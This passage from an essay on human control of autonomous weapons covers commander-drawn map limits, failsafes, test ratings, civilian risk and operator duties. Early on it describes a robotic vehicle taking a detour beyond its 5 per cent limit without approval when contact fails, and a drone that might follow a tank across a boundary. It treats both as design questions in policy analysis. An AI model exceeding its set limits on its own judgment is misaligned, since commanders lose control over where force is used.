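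Their example is a robotic vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message to the commander doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour at once. The commander approves it afterwards.

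On a forty-minute journey, the limit would be two minutes and the detour just under three, so few people would object. Hepworth and colleagues call this a failsafe, but it does the opposite of Carey's. Their machine is given more freedom when it loses contact, while Carey's weapon drops to its most restrictive mode when its permission runs out. More freedom makes sense for the vehicle, because stopping could kill the patient the mission is meant to save. With a weapon, it endangers people outside the mission. If a tank leaves the empty ground and drives towards the village, a drone that works out what to do from the commander's purpose might follow it across the line. Carey's rule is much safer for weapons, even though some tanks will escape.

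### How tight should the limits be?

A commander could follow any of these procedures and still set reckless limits. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, describe what the limits should cover:

- The weapon: which targets it may attack, where, for how long and with what effects, and when it must shut down or return.
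- The setting: whether civilians are present, and whether barriers, warnings or exclusion zones can keep them out.
- Supervision: whether a person can watch the weapon and intervene.

When one kind of control is weak, the others should be stricter. If the enemy can jam the link, the commander should allow fewer kinds of target. A weapon that operates for a long time needs a smaller area and a narrower description of its targets, since civilians are more likely to arrive. Boulanin and colleagues think most situations require all three kinds of control. A weapon that attacks only equipment might sometimes operate without live supervision, but one that attacks people probably couldn't, because a soldier may surrender at any moment.

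They also insist that human decisions at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* repeats the point and suggests that armies may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed. This is a serious objection to a map that staff draw on Monday for the rest of the week. It is weaker when a brigade commander activates one cell for 40 minutes just before launching an attack, because the commander is judging the circumstances of that attack.

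ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) requires the commander to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for changes that they could reasonably foresee. In the ambulance case, the captain would have had to consider every vehicle that the software might mistake for a military truck, across six square kilometres, for an hour. This is easier with a weapon that attacks a narrower range of targets. Deveraux describes an American sea mine from the Cold War, the Mark 60 CAPTOR, which launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine but ignored surface ships.

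The ICRC would also keep autonomous weapons out of any place where civilians are present. The most suitable targets are military by nature, such as radars and warships. A farmhouse, by contrast, becomes a military target only when soldiers use it and may stop being one when they leave. Armies already use most of their autonomous weapons within similar limits, usually with a person watching. It is harder to say whether Carey's and Deveraux's safeguards would justify going beyond those limits.

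### What if civilians move in?

Deveraux, like Hepworth and colleagues, illustrates ideas with invented missions, and neither Carey nor Devitt reports a trial. Claims about how well advance limits work therefore rest mostly on argument.

A cell that is empty when the commander classifies it can be occupied an hour later. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that civilians enter it in any ten minutes. The chance is then about 8 per cent over 40 minutes and 52 per cent over six hours. A commander with 20 such cells, each active for 40 minutes, has an 80 per cent chance that civilians enter at least one. Not all of them would die, since the software might recognise that they aren't targets. Shorter periods protect people much better, but the danger still adds up across a large front.

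Carey accepts that keeping the map accurate as the battle moves is "the real work", but points out that military staffs already produce the intelligence this requires. He also cites declared minefields as a precedent for limiting force by place. But the ICRC draws nearly the opposite lesson from mines, because states first tried restrictions and precautions and then moved to a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

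Commanders can try to keep civilians out with barriers and warnings. This works better at sea than in a town, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that it doesn't relieve anyone of the duty to distinguish civilians from soldiers. A commander could also classify an inhabited district as empty on a map, which would make an abuse like the Russian "red zone" in Kherson look like careful planning.

### Can commanders trust the rating?

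Carey's ceilings depend on how well each weapon performs in tests, and he concedes that a rating doesn't guarantee safety. Even a good test result allows for more error than it seems to, since a weapon that picks the wrong target once in 100 attacks would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 tests without a mistake.

Those odds also depend on the battlefield resembling the test range. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The figure may be reliable in ordinary light, but the enemy could have put out cardboard wheels to fool the software, or fog could make every vehicle look like a truck. The rating should therefore apply only to stated conditions, such as daylight and clear weather, and should lapse after a software update until someone has tested the new version.

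Ideally the weapon would stop attacking when it detected unfamiliar conditions, but Devitt doubts that software can reliably detect when its own output is untrustworthy. A person may have to judge before launch whether that output can be trusted, perhaps by checking for fog.

### Would commanders read the map before signing it?

Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people make the final decisions. That could bring back the problem he wanted to escape, because a tired commander may sign a neat draft as readily as an operator approves a target. Each signature would also cover many attacks.

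He replies that commanders can choose cells large enough to review properly, whereas an operator can't choose how fast targets arrive. This is a real advantage, but larger cells make the limits coarser. An area ten kilometres square contains 400 cells if each is 500 metres across. At one minute per cell, a review takes six hours and 40 minutes, by which time much of the map is out of date. With cells two kilometres across, there are only 25, and the review takes 25 minutes. But a cell that large is more likely to contain a farm or a clinic, so an honest commander would have to lower the ceiling for much more ground.

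Armies can at least test map reviews more safely than live approvals. An instructor could take a draft map, mark a cell that contains a known clinic as empty, and see whether the commander finds the error before anyone loads the map. Some measures that help operators should also help commanders, such as having a second officer classify the riskiest cells before seeing the software's answer.

Investigators would also have more evidence after a strike that went wrong. They would know who set each boundary, when they set it and when it expired, so they could ask whether that person had classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified. The inquiry would then start with the people who planned the attack, which is fairer than starting with a sergeant who had nine seconds to react. An honest misjudgement would still rarely lead to a war crimes conviction.

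### What is left for the operator to do?

If commanders set the limits, operators have fewer targets to approve, but before launch they should still check that the weapon has the current map, the right software, the correct time and the correct starting position. A 200-metre error in the starting position could shift every boundary by 200 metres.

In Deveraux's drone-shield scenario, the operator supervises the swarm on a tablet and can redirect it or end the mission. If the unit comes under attack, the commander may release the operator to join the fight. That is understandable when the drones attack only other drones. With weapons that attack vehicles, releasing the operator would remove the supervisor when confusion was greatest, so the weapons should stop attacking unless somebody else can take over the tablet.

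Devitt's directive can also assign soldiers near the weapon to watch it and intervene. They may see things that the map's author couldn't, such as a bus turning into a cell that was empty an hour ago. A sensible rule would let any operator close a cell immediately, but let only the commander loosen the restrictions. The closure should apply to every weapon that headquarters can still reach and every one that hasn't taken off. Operators will sometimes close cells for no good reason and lose targets, but the commander can reopen a cell after checking it.

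None of this helps once a weapon is out of contact. The decision to launch is then the last one any person makes about the attack. An operator who sees families walking towards a cell marked as empty on the map needs clear authority to keep the drone on the ground.
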